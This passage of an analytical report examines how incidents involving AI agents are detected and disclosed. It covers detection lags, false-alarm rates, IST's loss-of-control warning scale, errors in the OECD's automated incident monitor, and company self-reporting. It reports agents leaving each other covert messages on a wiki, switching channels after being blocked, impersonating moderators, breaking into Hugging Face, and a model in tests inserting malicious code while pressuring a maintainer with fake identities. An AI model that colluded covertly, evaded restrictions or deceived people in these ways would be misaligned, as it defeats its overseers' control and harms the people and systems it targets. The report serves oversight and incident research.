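OpenAI had far more data than the moderator and also missed what was happening. The timeline on collusion.wiki dates the first visits to the wiki from OpenAI-related addresses to 21 June, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July the company discovered that its agents were leaving each other messages and tried to prevent it, but the agents found another way to do so. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it.

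The Tencent fleet was much smaller than the one on DseWiki, but by then volunteers were watching urlquery. The fleet's activity jumped from four recorded scans on 3 October to its peak on 4 October, and the volunteers published a preliminary report that same day. DseWiki's edit history had shown a much more obvious burst in June, but hardly anyone was reading it.

### Why there is no typical lag

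The four lags have a mean of 79 days and a median of 55, but neither figure estimates how long agents usually go unrecognised. Both leave out fleets that nobody has found, which have the longest lags.

The same problem makes recent cases seem to have been recognised faster than older ones. A fleet that started on 28 September could have a known lag of at most 68 days by 5 December. Suppose two fleets start every month for a year, and outsiders recognise one of each pair after 10 days and the other after 500. At the end of the year, every known case would have a lag of 10 days, although the true average would be 255. The fall from 201 days to six may therefore be partly because recent cases with long lags are not yet known.

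The cases also aren't independent. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the search that found the wiki, and the wiki posts then helped investigators interpret the urlquery scans. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, both long lags could have been longer.

### Ordinary deployment

Most agents aren't breaking any rules, and a forecaster may just want to know how quickly companies are adopting them. Public counts of agent activity would be especially useful for this if they rose before the adoption figures in surveys and company reports. There seems to be no published comparison of these sources over the same months, and it would take several rises and falls to show that one regularly leads another.

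The available examples suggest that traffic figures rise only once people are using an agent. DataDome's count of requests from agents that operate web pages jumped in September 2026, the month Meta's Muse became fully available. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports 27% growth in August and a strong debut by Codex. Instruction files in code repositories could give more notice, since developers can add them before an agent starts work, but nobody has measured how much.

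Public data can at least be published quickly. HUMAN Security's August figures came out on 3 September, sooner than a quarterly survey's could have been. Research based on code archives is slower, and the trend line in Khosravani and Mockus's census was about three months old when the census came out.

Company reports can be equally quick and cover work that outsiders can't see. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Nesbitt's scan of critical open-source projects found AI credits in 5.32% of commits in July. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean Nesbitt's count was wrong. But anyone who used public code to estimate how heavily a leading AI company relied on its own agents would have guessed far too low.

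Anthropic's figure doesn't measure autonomy either, since its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work.

### False alarms over time

An early-warning system has to check its data repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst follows 100 series, such as the number of edits on a wiki or scans of a website, and checks each one daily. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number is:

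100 × 0.01 = 1 a day, or 365 a year

If four real deployments begin that year and the system catches them all, only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

The analyst could cut false alarms to one a month by setting a stricter threshold, so that only one check in 3,000 gives a false alarm. If the daily variation follows a bell curve, the threshold would rise from 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations above normal. A deployment that raised a series by 2.3 standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on about one day in seven, instead of every second day.

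Another option is to wait for a second alarm the next day. If errors on successive days are independent, the chance of a false alarm on two given days in a row is one in 10,000. This would leave about four false alarms a year, so around half of all alarms would be real, and each would come a day later. But a change in labelling, like those in Cloudflare's data, lasts longer than a day, so it would pass the two-day test and could set off false alarms in dozens of related series at once.

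Real series can also swing sharply without an obvious cause. In April 2026, agent traffic to education sites on HUMAN Security's network fell by 96.8% from the month before. An alarm sensitive enough to detect August's 27% growth would go off often in a category this volatile.

Unusual activity is easier to detect on sites that get little traffic. On DseWiki, ordinary users would almost never have triggered an alarm set at ten edits a day. Spam would have been the main source of false alarms, and the moderator's reaction shows how easily a person could dismiss a real alarm.

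### A scale for loss of control

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they watch for an attack. They decide in advance which signs would matter and then look for them, a method called indications and warning. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) applies this method to AI systems that people can no longer restrain or correct. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred.

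IST proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of people, including coordination with other AI systems that gets round human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

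The warning level depends on where these behaviours have occurred and how often.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
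| 5 | Control fails, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

On 6 August, IST placed that summer's incidents at level 2. It considered the attack on Hugging Face, three cases in which Anthropic's models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the most serious of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. IST chose level 2 because the behaviour had spread from test environments to real systems, and because all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

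The scale's wording would also support a higher level. IST identified three indicators in the open-source case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and the description of level 4 includes three indicators in a single case. It is unclear whether one item from that description is enough or all are required. Several incidents with a shared pattern at two companies also resemble level 3. In IST's favour, all these incidents began in tests, so it is debatable whether they count as real use.

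The February report already cites evidence, from research and from systems in use, of all seven indicators, which seems enough for level 2. If so, the level was the same before and after an AI agent broke into another company, and the scale gave no warning.

IST made its August assessment before the wiki became public. The wiki agents wrote where they weren't supposed to, impersonated moderators and cooperated to get round their restrictions, which could arguably also count as three indicators in one case. IST relied on disclosures by the companies and the institute, so its assessment could only be as timely as those disclosures. If anyone had understood the posts that the moderator deleted on 2 June, there would have been evidence of an incident on a real website 65 days earlier.

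### An automated incident monitor

Software could do some of the watching. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and adds AI-generated summaries. The monitor created at least three entries for the wiki.

| Entry | Main error |
|---|---|
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* | Dates the start to May 2023 |
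| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* | Dates the takeover to spring 2024 |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | Combines the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face |

The edits began in May 2026. The language model may have produced the wrong years by guessing which year "this spring" referred to in news reports.

These errors would mislead anyone who used the entries as data. A start date of May 2023 would make the detection lag more than three years instead of 103 days. A chart of incidents by year would show two that never happened, one in 2023 and one in 2024. The combined entry would also hide that two fleets were probably involved in 2026.

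An earlier entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), contradicts itself. It describes breaches at the companies Hugging Face and Modal, then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network.

A person could correct these errors in a few minutes by reading the articles. Even without them, the monitor would only record what journalists had already found, so it couldn't detect agents that nobody had written about.

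### Reports from the operators

The alternative to searching for traces is to have operators report incidents themselves, since they have much better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive information such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history.

OpenAI's reporting has so far been voluntary. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the wiki similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who found the wiki posts, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported them immediately.

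OpenAI published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki agents. The framework sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, note that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

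Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. Most of its reports therefore came between two and a half and five and a half months after the behaviour, so OpenAI wasn't clearly faster than the outsiders who found the wiki. OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

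Anthropic was also slow to find some of its own incidents. In late July it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three cases in IST's assessment. The earliest was from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months.

Companies are also hard to compare when reporting is voluntary. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by a group that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic published more detail. METR warns that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

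A legal duty to report would help with incidents that a company knows about and would prefer to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the wiki episode proved the need for mandatory rules. Such rules would have to define an incident broadly enough to include agents that misuse a website without causing a conventional security breach. They would also have to require companies to look for incidents, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the months before it. The date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission isn't public, so it's unclear whether official reporting was faster in the wiki case.

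Public searches can find incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet, and they seem to speed up disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki agents the day after the researchers published their findings, and Tencent responded two days after the full report on its fleet. A reporting duty would do little about operators who are anonymous, criminal or outside the law's reach, so outsiders would still depend on whatever traces those operators' agents left.
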